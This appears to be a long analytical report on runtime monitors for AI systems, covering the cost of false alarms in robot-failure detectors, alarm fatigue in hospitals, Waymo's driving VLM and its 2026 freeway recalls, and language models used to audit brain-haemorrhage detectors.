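The team tuned the monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch about 121 of 137 failures, saving 11 resets' worth of time. It would also stop 63 successful runs, losing 78 resets' worth. The net loss is 67 resets over 800 completed tasks, or 0.0835 per task (95% interval 0.03 to 0.14). Each task would therefore take about 28% more time than with no monitor. Even at the intended 5% rate, the monitor would have lost more time than it saved. For π0.5, it would save time only if its false-alarm rate were below 0.45%, and the actual rate was 7.04%.

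A better detector would not change this by much. Even one that identified every failure at the first step (*d* = 1 and *t* = 0) would save only the 220 steps of each failed run, which are worth 0.23 resets. Stopping on its alarms would break even at a false-alarm rate of 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms come.

These limits depend on the cost of a reset, which the team chose rather than measured on a real robot. Ten times the cost of a successful run is plausible if a person has to rearrange the table, but too high if the robot can tidy up by itself. The result still holds if a reset costs only twice as much as a successful run. The gripper monitor's break-even rate then rises to about 4%, but the monitor still loses 0.055 resets per task.

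### Good scores from monitors that lost money

The team tested four kinds of monitor: the gripper monitor, a measure of jerky movements, a measure of disagreement among π0.5's possible actions, and two versions of SAFE that read OpenVLA-OFT's activations. They evaluated each one on five conventional measures of detection and timing, over several sets of runs. The monitors passed 61 of these 75 tests, but on cost, none of the 15 combinations of monitor and set of runs was clearly better than never intervening. The tests overlap, so the 75 results aren't independent.

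The monitors cost more than they saved for different reasons. The gripper monitor raised its alarms too late. One version of SAFE ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate was 26.5% on tasks it had not seen, although the team had again aimed for 5%. This added the equivalent of about half a reset per task. The disagreement monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but its estimated cost was slightly higher than that of no monitor. A detector with ordinary delays and misses saves less than an ideal one, so fewer false alarms are enough to cancel out the savings.

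The team chose each threshold to minimise cost, and in five of eight set-ups the threshold was so high that the monitor raised no alarms on new runs.

Run length also inflated some of the scores, as it can in other robot tests. All 262 failures reached the time limit, and the gripper monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 on complete runs to 0.637 when it had only the early part of each run. By the time a monitor can identify a failure from run length, stopping the robot saves little time.

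Sending the robot into the recovery script instead of resetting it reduced the extra harm from the same alarms by a factor of between 3 and 13. Even so, no monitor clearly improved on leaving the robot alone in the main tests. A monitor might do so with a more skilful recovery, since the script made the same few movements whatever had gone wrong.

None of these monitors was a general VLM. A VLM might detect that a robot has picked the wrong object long before the time limit, which would save more of the run. But the first language-model monitor of a simulated car raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary frames. A VLM that could trigger resets would need a false-alarm rate below about 3% per run, even if it identified every failure immediately, and each run contains many frames.

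### When failures are common or cause damage

The break-even false-alarm rate rises when the robot fails more often, because there are more failures to catch and fewer successes to interrupt. The rise slows as the robot gets worse, because a success interrupted by a false alarm may then take several attempts to repeat. For the version of OpenVLA-OFT with the noisiest movements, which failed in 87 of 150 runs, an ideal detector would break even at a false-alarm rate of about 10%. SAFE gave a net benefit in three of six tests on the weakened policies. The largest benefit, 0.043 resets per task, came where the robot failed 34% of the time.

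A second influence is how much harm a failure does. The failures in RESCUE were mild, because the robot ran out of time and nothing broke. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' formula has no term for damage, but it is easy to extend. Let *D* be the damage from a failure that nobody stops, measured in resets, and assume that every correct alarm comes early enough to prevent it. The extended formula is

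*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × [*c*(*T* − *t*) + *D*] / *L*

*L* also rises, because it includes *C*, the cost of completing the task without a monitor, and *C* grows by *Dp* / (1 − *p*) when failures cause damage. The table shows how high the false-alarm rate can be before stopping on alarms costs more than it saves, with the other OpenVLA-OFT values held fixed.

| Failure rate | Ideal detector, lost time only | Gripper monitor, lost time only | Gripper monitor, damage of 1 reset | Gripper monitor, damage of 10 resets |
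|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 13.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 11% | 50% |
| 34% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 22% | 67% |

Whether a monitor is worth using depends far more on how much damage a failure does than on how good the detector is. If each unstopped failure did damage equivalent to only 0.6 resets, the gripper monitor would break even at its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%. A monitor that is worth using on an arm that handles glassware may not be worth using on one that stacks plastic blocks.

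The assumption about timing is generous, however. An alarm at step 133 can't save a glass that the robot dropped at step 60. If only half of the correct alarms come in time, only half of *D* belongs in the numerator.

### Similar false stops on very different robots

*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one monitor on four policies with very different failure rates. The monitor, OGAM, tracks the policy's attention, meaning which parts of the camera image most influence its next action. It totals this attention separately for the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, everything else in the scene, and the gripper. It then compares the pattern over time with that of a successful run of the same kind of task, stretching or compressing time so that slowness alone doesn't count as a difference. If the patterns differ too much for three seconds,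 the robot stops.

This partly addresses the problem of a robot smoothly doing the wrong thing, because the monitor has information about which objects the instruction named. In one run, the policy's attention moved to a plate instead of the bowl and drawer it was supposed to use, and OGAM stopped the robot after 5 seconds of a possible 20. In most of the failures OGAM missed, the robot attended to the right object but fumbled it.

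The tests used 130 reworded instructions for ten simulated kitchen tasks. All four policies could do the tasks with the original wording. The team set the threshold from successful runs, aiming for 5% false stops, but their method doesn't guarantee that limit for new runs.

| Policy | Failure rate | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Share of stops that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 52% | 58 of 67 | 3 of 63 (4.8%) | 95% |
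| UniVLA | 19% | 24 of 25 | 3 of 105 (2.9%) | 89% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 12% | 13 of 15 | 5 of 115 (4.3%) | 72% |
| π0.5 | 8% | 11 of 11 | 5 of 119 (4.2%) | 69% |

By the usual measures, OGAM did best on π0.5, where it caught every failure and caught them soonest. But nearly a third of its stops there were mistakes, compared with one in 20 on OpenVLA.

Darwish and colleagues report the robot time saved, between 39% and 72% of the length of failed runs, but not the cost of false stops. If a failed run and a reset cost the same as in RESCUE, OGAM would break even if it stopped roughly 4% of OpenVLA's successful runs, 1.7% of UniVLA's, 1.0% of OpenVLA-OFT's and 1.3% of π0.5's. All four actual rates are higher, though one fewer false stop would have put OpenVLA below its break-even rate. This is only a rough comparison because the two experiments use different tasks and time limits, but it suggests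 that a 3% to 5% false-stop rate suits a robot that fails about half the time better than one that usually succeeds.

### Most alarms on a reliable robot are false

A robot that fails in 8% of its runs is far from ready for most jobs. Suppose π0.5 improved until it failed only once in 1,000 runs, and OGAM still caught every failure and stopped 4.2% of the runs that would have succeeded. In 10,000 runs, OGAM would stop 10 failures and about 420 of these runs, so only one stop in 43 would be correct. If π0.5 failed only once in 10,000 runs, one stop in 421 would be correct.

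If a robot fails once in 1,000 runs, the false-stop rate would have to fall to 0.1% for half of the stops to be right. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an engineer would need about 3,000 successful runs with no false stops. Darwish and colleagues had at most 119 successful runs for each policy.

A monitor can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false, as a smoke detector is. With RESCUE's prices, stopping 4.2% of successes to catch one failure in 1,000 would be worthwhile if each failure did more damage than about 46 resets. A robot that works near people might do that much damage when it fails, but one that sorts parcels is unlikely to.

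### What people do when most alarms are false

The calculation so far assumes that every alarm gets the same response. If a person has to respond, false alarms may also make them less responsive to true ones. Hospitals have dealt with this problem, called alarm fatigue, for decades.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, and the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. The paper also describes a patient's death in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. None of the staff on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue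 had contributed to the death.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care, and 1.0% of those on an ordinary ward, required action. The table shows the team's model estimates of how long nurses outside the room took to respond to a potentially critical alarm.

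| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The nurses took two to three times as long to respond when the patient's monitor had recently produced many useless alarms. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were, so it doesn't prove that the useless alarms caused the delay. A nurse may also reasonably respond more slowly to an alarm that has already gone off 80 times for no reason.

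*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* supports a causal link a little more directly. It compared 15 care providers using standard alarm settings with 15 using settings adjusted to each patient. The second group had fewer alarms and dealt with a larger share of them.

In the break-even formula, a slower response raises *t* and an ignored alarm lowers *d*, so a monitor with too many false alarms costs more and saves less. The formula treats *t* and *d* as independent of the false-alarm rate, so it probably overstates how many false alarms an operator watching several robots could tolerate.

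Alarm fatigue may be small for alarms that people take seriously. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues studied 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments (*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, 2025). Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms within 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour slowed them by one second. For less severe alarms, the typical time was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added a second. One nurse still compared the constant alarms to the boy who cried wolf. The most severe alarms had their own sound, and staff had to silence them at the bedside. A robot operator could similarly reserve the loudest alarm for failures that might hurt someone and let a stalled arm time out.

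## Waymo's driving system and its general vision-language model

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, puts a general model inside its driving system, whereas the car, drone and robot experiments kept the general model separate from the system it watched. By Waymo's own count, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in 2026 they repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, and one tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. A general model ought to help with such mistakes, since most adults would know what traffic cones and the police cars meant.

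### A fast encoder and a slower general model

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a blog post from December 2025, describes one large model with three main parts:

1. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It produces embeddings and a list of objects with their attributes, and Waymo designed it for rapid reactions.
2. The driving VLM works from camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on driving data. Its purpose is to bring Gemini's knowledge of the world to rare and complex scenes.
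3. The world decoder receives the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and generates trajectories, which are paths for the car to follow.

Waymo illustrates the VLM's purpose with a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lane beside it is empty, a system that looked only for free space would drive through. The VLM can recognise the fire and send the decoder a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. As with the truck carrying traffic lights, the difficulty is in interpreting the objects rather than locating them. Waymo gives no figures on how often the VLM changes what a car does.

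The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a large "teacher" and uses it to train a smaller "student" with a similar structure, a process called distillation. Waymo says the student keeps the teacher's superior performance, but it has not published a test of what the student retains about rare scenes. A student could match its teacher on almost every mile and still lack knowledge that is needed only once in a million miles.

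The post also omits how long the VLM takes to respond and how often it runs. Waymo doesn't describe a fast detector that calls the VLM, like the one in the research drone. The VLM supplies only one of the decoder's inputs.

### An earlier model that drove by itself

Waymo's researchers had already tried giving a general model the whole job. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, fine-tuned Gemini to drive from camera video. EMMA also receives a route instruction, such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions, and it writes the car's future positions as text:

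future positions = *G*(instruction, past positions, video)

Here *G* is the fine-tuned Gemini model. The researchers chose Gemini because it has learned from the internet, whereas specialist driving models learn from limited driving data. One of EMMA's tasks was to detect temporary blockages caused by construction or emergencies, so Waymo's researchers were working on this problem well before the failures of 2026. Hwang and colleagues note that detecting these blockages requires combining several cues in a scene.

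EMMA can also write a rationale for its driving. It describes the scene, locates the important objects, describes their behaviour and picks one of 12 general decisions, such as keeping its current low speed. Training EMMA to do this improved its driving. But it drove about equally well whether it wrote the rationale before or after the trajectory, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that a car short of time could skip the rationale.

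Such a rationale may help engineers understand a decision, but it is a poor way to check whether the decision is right. The same model produces both the explanation and the path, and during training an algorithm derived the "decision" from the path the car had actually taken. If EMMA misread a scene, it could well write a plausible explanation for the wrong path.

EMMA could not use lidar or radar, and it needed more computing power than conventional driving models. The 2025 design seems to address the first problem with the sensor fusion encoder and the second with distillation. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) includes rationales in a diagram of this design, so its VLM apparently produces explanations too.

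### Where the general knowledge sits

In Waymo's published design, the driving VLM adds information to the decoder's inputs, and the decoder learns in training how much weight to give it. The VLM is not an overseer, which would judge the driving system's plan separately and have the authority to stop it. If the VLM signals a fire and the decoder still generates a path past it, the VLM cannot block that path. Waymo also trains the parts together, so errors in the final output lead to adjustments throughout the model. This probably makes the VLM more useful to the decoder, but it also makes the VLM less independent.

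Other parts of Waymo's operation come closer to oversight:

| Part | When it works | What it does | How separate it is from the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving VLM | During the drive | Gives the decoder information about the scene | Part of the driver |
| Validation layer | During the drive | Checks the trajectories | A separate layer that draws on the driver's own outputs |
| Critic | After the drive | Flags poor driving in the logs | A separate model with the same origin |
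| Remote assistance | During the drive | Brings in human help | Human |

The validation layer most closely resembles the checker in a Simplex design. Waymo calls it separate and rigorous but does not explain which tests it applies or what the car does when a trajectory fails one. It appears to rely on the structured part of the model's output, which includes objects, their attributes and the lane layout. That information is well suited to detecting a likely collision, but a trajectory into an empty closed lane might pass unless the model had already marked the lane as closed.

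The Critic looks for poor driving in recorded trips. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the driver on them and tests it in a simulator, where the Critic checks the fix. This process can prevent a mistake from recurring, but only after it has happened once. The Critic also comes from the same foundation model as the driver, so the two may share mistakes.

Waymo does not mention remote assistance in the December post. In a recall filing from the following summer, it briefly reports having enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter a freeway construction zone. Waymo does not explain in the filing whether the car or a person initiates contact, or how long help takes to arrive.

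A general model built into the driving system can make the car slow down a little at a weak sign of a problem, without anyone having to respond to an alarm. A separate monitor, like the one for the simulated car, can only raise an alarm or do nothing. The drawback of building the model in is that without separate alarms, it is hard to measure how often the model recognises a problem.

### Closed freeways and the June recall

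Waymo's most detailed public account of the freeway failures is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed on 17 June with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The first incidents were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones planned in advance. According to Waymo, the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes.

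On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the driving system had wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles, which were all the vehicles with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

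The recall was a software update. In the amended filing that NHTSA received on 2 July, Waymo described three main changes: the cars would recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, according to the filing, although MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July.

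### California's freeway ban and the November recalls

The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

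The patrol was running a traffic break, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by a first traffic break but staying behind the police anyway, because a police car swerving with its lights on probably doesn't want to be passed. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement may not have applied to a traffic break on an open freeway.

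California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a department spokesperson says the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed earlier incidents on 18 May. Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets but kept operating on surface streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain.

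Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Its documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Waymo had no software fix by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

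The other recall followed a collision and concerns how the cars respond to police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The defect was that a car could stop for an officer but not stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

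### What the crash record measures

In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction was 841 crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. Waymo's cars also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

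An independent study also found a large benefit. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counts 64 crashes that were probably serious enough to report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS study covers fewer miles and counts a different kind of crash, so it supports Waymo's general claim but can't confirm the 82% figure.

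This record is compatible with the recalls, because a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone still adds crash-free miles to the total. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page, with data through December 2025, compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets. If the newer analysis uses the same benchmarks, the 82% figure is weak evidence about freeways, where most of the 2026 failures happened.

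### Missed, outweighed or never consulted

Waymo's account of the June recall doesn't mention the driving VLM, and the company left the form's field for describing the cause blank. The VLM may have missed the closures, or it may have recognised them while the decoder gave more weight to something else. It may also have responded too late or not run at all. The filing doesn't list the software's components, so the VLM's presence in these cars is itself inferred from the December post.

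Two other public recall reports give some evidence about whether the driving system as a whole recognised each situation. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes cars on faster roads that might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus, or began to, and then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

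| Failure | Did the system recognise the situation? | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 recall | Yes, at first | Moved off too early |
| Ramp closures, April 2026 | No | Drove past the signs |
| Flooded lanes, May 2026 recall | Yes | Slowed but did not stop |
| Coned-off lanes, May 2026 | Unclear | Drove between the cones |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Not public | Entered and kept driving |
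| Hand signals, November 2026 recall | Yes, at first | Stopped but might not stay stopped |

In three of the six cases, the system recognised enough to begin the right response but didn't complete it. More general knowledge might not have helped unless it also changed what the car did next. In the collision at the intersection, for example, a person would know that an officer hidden behind a van was still directing traffic, but a VLM that judged only the current image would not have seen the officer. It would have needed a memory of the previous few seconds, just as GPT-4o needed video to detect that a robot had closed a box.

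Fixing one version of a problem may also leave others in place. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's school bus update failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### Whether a separate overseer would have helped

These failures show that a highly skilled driving system can have access to a general model's knowledge and still misjudge how to respond to a scene. Waymo hasn't described a general model with the authority to stop its cars, so the failures are not evidence against separate overseers.

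A separate overseer looks most useful where the driving system had the wrong priorities. Its only task could be to check whether the car was about to enter a closed lane, so other hazards would not affect its answer. But those hazards may have been real, and Waymo does not identify them. If an overseer had forced a car back into its original lane, it might have caused the crash that the lane change was meant to avoid.

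The case is weaker where the driver did not recognise the closure, because an overseer built on Gemini and using the same cameras might miss it too. Simple software that checked routes against an up-to-date list of closed ramps would have been enough for the planned closures in Phoenix, without a generalist.

False alarms would be the main drawback. At about half a million rides a week, Waymo's cars gave roughly 2.9 million rides between 1 October and 9 November, with 11 closed-lane incidents, or one per 260,000 rides. An overseer that raised one false alarm per 1,000 rides would have raised about 2,900 in that period, or some 70 a day across the fleet. A small team of remote assistants could check that many if each alarm only slowed the car and sent them a picture. But if each alarm stopped a car in a freeway lane, the overseer could easily do more harm than the closed-lane incidents did.

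An alarm from one car could also protect others. Five cars made the same mistake on 19 April, and seven did on 18 May. Waymo's safety committee met the day after each incident. If several cars entered the same closure, an immediate alarm from the first could have kept the rest away.

Waymo could test much of this on its own recordings. It could show a separate general model the seconds before each incident, along with many hours of ordinary freeway driving, and count how many closures the model recognised and how many false alarms it raised. If the model recognised most of the closures, Waymo could check whether the VLM in the car had also recognised them. That would show whether the driving system failed to recognise the closures or recognised them but failed to act.

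## Language models checking brain-haemorrhage detectors

Some hospitals use a specialist AI to check computed tomography (CT) scans of the head for intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull. The AI flags suspicious scans so that a radiologist can read them sooner. The radiologist reads the other scans too and writes a report on every one, so the hospital has an expert's answer for each case, which Waymo lacks. A general language model can then compare the report with the detector's result.

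Hospitals need a check like this because a detector may perform differently after purchase. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) pools 12 studies of commercial detectors, which caught about 90% of bleeds and raised false alarms on 5% of scans without bleeds. New scanners, scan settings or different patients can change these rates. Reviewing thousands of scans by hand is too expensive, and radiologists often don't comply when hospitals ask them to confirm each result. But their reports already state whether a scan shows a bleed, and they are usually more accurate than the detector. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, trainee radiologists caught 96% of the bleeds in 2,153 scans, while the detector caught 84%.

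### Reading the reports once a day

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of this approach. The test used 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. A commercial detector made by Viz.ai had flagged 1,469 of them. Once a day, a program gathered the new radiology reports and extracted the "impression", a short summary of the radiologist's conclusions. Eight open-weight language models each received the impression and answered whether it described an acute haemorrhage and, if so, what type. If at least four of the eight answered yes, the scan counted as positive. GPT-4o classified the same impressions separately, and none of the models received the scans.

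Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the impressions. They judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify, such as those that reported only "no change" from an earlier scan. The table shows how some of the models did on the other 1,490.

| Language model | Correct overall | Correct when the report described a bleed | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 79% | 85% | 72% |
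| GPT-4o | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 95% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 51% | 55% | 45% |
| Vote of the eight open models | 65% | 88% | 37% |

The sample was deliberately hard, which helps explain why these scores look poor for such a simple task. The radiologists reviewed every case in which the vote disagreed with the detector, and only a few in which the two agreed. The published figures imply about 1,660 disagreements, which made up nearly the whole sample.

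The 65% is therefore roughly how often the vote was right when it disagreed with the detector. Out of 100 disagreements, about 56 were real differences between the detector and the radiologist, 30 were misreadings of the report by the language models, and 14 involved an unclear report. The models often counted bruising on the scalp as a bleed inside the skull, because the prompt said "intracranial" but didn't explain what to exclude.

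### Whether a group of models is better than one

Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of language models is more reliable than a single model. Their main evidence is that a vote of all nine models had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.57, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o alone. The coefficient is 1 when two sets of yes-or-no labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance.

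But these scores measure how well the language models' labels matched the detector's results. A monitor that copied the detector would score 1, so a higher score doesn't show that a monitor is more accurate. In the comparison with human reviewers, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o each did much better than the vote of eight. That comparison is biased against the vote, because the sample included nearly every case where the vote was wrong and the detector was right, but only some of GPT-4o's mistakes. A random sample of reports would be a fairer test.

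### How small labelling errors distort the result

When Flanders and colleagues used the language models' labels as the correct answers, the detector seemed to catch only 46% to 53% of bleeds, depending on which models supplied the labels. These figures are low partly because the models misread some reports. Correcting the labels from the eight-model vote to match the human review would raise the 46% figure to roughly 60%, assuming that the vote and the detector were right whenever they agreed.

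More careful preparation helps. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, refined their GPT-4o prompt on 400 hand-labelled reports from Emory University and tested it on another 100. GPT-4o recognised 96% of positive findings and 97% of negative ones. The team then used it to label the rest of the 52,719 reports. Judged by these labels, the hospital's detector caught 81.5% of 3,136 haemorrhages, compared with 93.6% in the figures for its US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance. It caught 96% of bleeds larger than 10 millimetres but only 75% of small ones. It raised false alarms on 2.6% of scans without a bleed, compared with 7.7% in the clearance figures.

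Small labelling errors could change the 81.5% figure a lot, because most scans show no bleed. GPT-4o labelled about 45,000 scans as negative, and the detector seemed to miss 580 bleeds. If GPT-4o had wrongly reported a bleed for 1% of the negative scans, about 450 of those apparent misses would be scans that the detector had correctly read as negative. The detector's real detection rate would then be about 95%. A test on 100 reports is too small to rule out a 1% error rate. Many of the misses are probably real, since small bleeds are harder to detect, but radiologists would have to review the 580 cases to find out how many.

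Language models can also help a hospital work out why a detector raises false alarms. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, applied GPT-4 Turbo to reports on 332,809 scans from 37 radiology practices. Aidoc, a commercial detector, had flagged 13,569 of the scans. Radiologists reviewed a random 200 of these and found that GPT-4 Turbo had misclassified one report. The odds that a flag was false were about seven times higher with Philips scanners and nearly four times higher when the image contained artifacts. A hospital could use these findings to adjust its scanners or ask the vendor for a fix. But a sample of only flagged scans can't show how many bleeds the detector missed.

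### How independent the radiologist is

The language model in these studies provides a second opinion by turning the radiologist's conclusion into a label that a program can compare with the detector's result. The model doesn't read scans better than the detector, so the check is only as good and as independent as the radiologist's reading.

In the study by Flanders and colleagues, the radiologists had access to the detector's result when they wrote their reports. If a radiologist looks less carefully because the detector has not flagged a scan, and so misses a small bleed, the report and the detector agree and the monitor records a success. This kind of monitor cannot detect errors that the radiologist copies from the detector.

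Radiologists also make mistakes. In the sample that Rohren and colleagues reviewed, radiologists caught 93.6% of the bleeds with the detector's help. When a radiologist misses a bleed that the detector has flagged, the monitor wrongly counts the flag as a false alarm. Such a disagreement could be a reason to look at the scan again. Comparing the two results as soon as the report is finished might still help the patient, but a daily check may be too late.

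A day's delay matters much less for tracking performance over months. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry that collects AI results and anonymous reports from hospitals, and uses commercial language models to infer a "surrogate ground truth" from the reports. The registry covers intracranial haemorrhage and 11 other uses of imaging AI, according to ACR. Even if the language models make some mistakes, a rise in their disagreements with the detector can reveal a problem, provided that their error rate stays about the same. A new report template could change that rate, so the hospital would have to check a sample of reports before blaming the detector.

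### Five image models voting on the same scan

A monitor that has to warn the radiologist before the report is written needs another source of information. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), developed at Stanford, which uses the scan itself. Five specialist image models, all trained to detect haemorrhage, analyse the same scan as the commercial detector, and the number that agree with the detector indicates how far to trust its result. EMM includes no general-purpose model. It needs only the detector's final answer, so it works with commercial products whose internal workings are secret.

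The team tested EMM with an FDA-cleared detector on 2,919 scans. The published counts imply that the detector missed 532 of 1,315 bleeds and raised false alarms on 60 of the 1,604 other scans.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The detector was right in 91% of the cases where all five models agreed with it and in 65% of the others, so agreement is a useful signal. But in 138 cases, all five models repeated the detector's mistake. These included 117 missed bleeds, 22% of the detector's total. Most of these cases involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding. A radiologist using EMM would be told to have more confidence in these wrong results, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase the risk of a misdiagnosis.

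A single dissenting vote was too common to justify a warning. When the detector reported a bleed, EMM gave a low-confidence warning if two or fewer of the five models agreed. When the detector reported no bleed, EMM gave this warning only if all five models disagreed. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 scans. A warning is needless if the detector's result was correct.

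| Scans with a bleed | Missed bleeds with a warning | Needless warnings on "no bleed" results | False positives with a warning | Needless warnings on "bleed" results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 of 121 | 11 | 8 of 26 | 9 |
| 15% | 11 of 61 | 13 | 10 of 32 | 5 |
| 5% | 4 of 20 | 14 | 11 of 36 | 1 |

EMM therefore caught about a fifth of the missed bleeds and a third of the false positives. Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about "no bleed" results aren't worthwhile when only 5% of scans show a bleed, because the false-alarm rate (1.4%) is higher than the relative gain in accuracy (0.41%). This seems too strict. They amount to 14 needless reviews for every four missed bleeds caught, and an undetected bleed can do far more harm than a second look at a scan. However, the radiologist would have read the scan anyway and might have found the bleed without a warning. The calculation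 also assumes that radiologists always correct the detector's mistakes after a warning.

### What each arrangement costs

EMM can warn radiologists while they are reading a scan. Carey, in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, reports that the warning appears as a red, yellow or green signal. To work this fast, EMM needs a new set of image models for each condition, and labelled scans to train them. Fang and colleagues used up to 18,370 scans, though the benefit of adding more began to level off at around 10,000. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), members of the team add that performance differed by gender, age and race.

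For each condition, a language model needs only a new prompt and enough hand-labelled reports to test it. Rohren and colleagues expected the cost to be minimal compared with manual review, according to AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*. The language model's false alarms don't interrupt anyone during a reading, but someone still has to review the disagreements. The vote of eight models produced about 1,660 disagreements, or 56 per 1,000 scans. By the estimate above, around 17 of those 56 came from misread reports.

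### Reading the scan without a report

A general VLM that could read head scans reliably would combine the two approaches. It could warn the radiologist in time and would need no special training for each condition. The published results are not yet good enough. In *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage from Computed Tomography Images* (2025), GPT-4o caught 79% of bleeds and raised false alarms on 42.5% of images without one. If 5% of scans showed a bleed, it would correctly flag about 40 in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 400. *Where Are We Now?* (2026) tested general models from 2024 on single slices of head scans, and they were right 59% to 62% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a medical student.

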